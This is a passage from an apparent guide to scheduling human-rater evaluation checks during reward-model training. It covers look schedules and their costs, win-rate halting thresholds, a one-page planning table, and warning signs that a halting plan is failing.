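| Five of 400 | $6,900 | $9,400 | $600 | $2,000 |
| Two of 1,000, at steps 500 and 1,000 | $1,800 | $4,000 | $700 | $2,600 |
| One of 2,000, at step 1,000 | $1,400 | $5,300 | $1,300 | $5,300 |
| Four of 200, then one of 1,200 | $2,800 | $5,900 | $600 | $2,300 |

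Two large looks are much better than five small ones for a five-point fall, because each large look catches it 89% of the time. They also waste slightly less training, since the small looks miss the fall so often. Five small looks are better for a ten-point fall, because 400 judgements nearly always reveal it, and their advantage grows as computing gets more expensive.

If training is cheap and the likely falls are small, a single large check at the end costs least. A team that does not know how large a fall to expect could use the schedule in the last row, where the early looks catch sudden collapses and the final one catches moderate declines. These figures are based on ratings arriving at once. In practice, 20 general raters working five hours a day would need about a day to produce 400 usable judgements, and the run would advance nearly 100 steps in that time.

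Looks that use many judgements can also halt runs for falls too small to matter. With 1,000 judgements and a 2.5% false-alarm limit, the team halts at an observed win rate of 46.9% or lower, so it would stop a model with a true win rate of 47% almost half the time. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing whether a new version of an AI agent has become worse, avoids this by requiring a difference that is both statistically significant and large enough to matter. In the invented plan, a look at 400 judgements also requires a large enough difference, because its halting threshold of 44.2% is below the 45% that the team cares about.

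### A one-page plan to fill in

The example column includes the second batch and the release test. It also allows for two extra looks in response to warning signs.

| Decision | Example | Your run |
|---|---|---|
| True performance | Which answer is more accurate and useful to the person who asked | |
| Prompts at each look | 400 new ones: 40% writing, 30% coding, 30% advice | |
| Raters | 20 people who did not help train the reward model, at most 25 comparisons each | |
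| Harms measured separately | False claims and unsafe advice, each with its own prompts and limit | |
| First reference | The starting model | |
| New reference | A checkpoint with a win rate above 55.8% | |
| Smallest decline that matters | A 45% win rate | |
| Looks | Steps 200, 400, 600, 800 and 1,000, and up to two extra | |
| Halt | Win rate below 44.2% | |
| Second batch | 400 more judgements if the win rate is 44.2% to 45.9%; halt if they are also below 45.9% | |
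| Risk of a false halt | 5.9%, or 8.1% with both extra looks | |
| Chance of catching the smallest decline | 54% at one look | |
| Who sees the ratings | Two people outside the training team | |
| Who may overrule a halt | The same two, if both agree and write down a measurement fault | |
| After a halt | Check the measurement, then buy 1,050 new judgements; resume only above 48.0% | |
| Restarts allowed | Two | |
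| Before release | 1,050 new judgements; release only above 48.0% | |
| Rating budget | $8,000 for planned looks, $4,200 for each alarm and $4,200 for the release test | |

### Signs that the plan is failing

Too many false halts suggest that the judgements vary more than the plan assumes. Under the original rule, a team should expect about one false halt in 20 sound runs, and the chance of four or more is only 1.5%. The team can find the problem sooner by splitting each look into four random batches of 100. Within a look, the batches' win rates should have a standard deviation of about 5 points. If the standard deviation is closer to 8 points over several looks, the standard error of a look is about 4 points, and the risk of a false halt over the run is about 32%. The likely cause is a few raters with strong tastes supplying whole batches.

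Careless raters are harder to notice because they pull the results towards 50%. If half their choices were random, the chance of catching a 40% win rate at one look would drop from 96% to 37%. A few control pairs, in which one answer is known to be better, would reveal the problem.

The limit should change if the share of ties grows. If half the comparisons are ties, the standard error shrinks to 1.8 points, and the 1% limit should move up to 45.9%. One look would then catch a 45% win rate 69% of the time, compared with 32% under the old limit. The team should write this adjustment into the plan beforehand.

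Slow ratings are another warning sign. In the invented run, the 200 steps between looks take about 50 hours. If the ratings take longer than that, the team should pause training at each look or schedule fewer looks.

If a plan has never halted a run, the team cannot tell from that alone whether its models are sound or its rule is broken. To test the rule, someone outside the training team can secretly submit an old checkpoint known to win only 40% of comparisons with the reference. The rule should halt 96% of the time, so if it fails to halt in two separate tests, something is almost certainly wrong with the prompts, the raters or the software that counts the votes.
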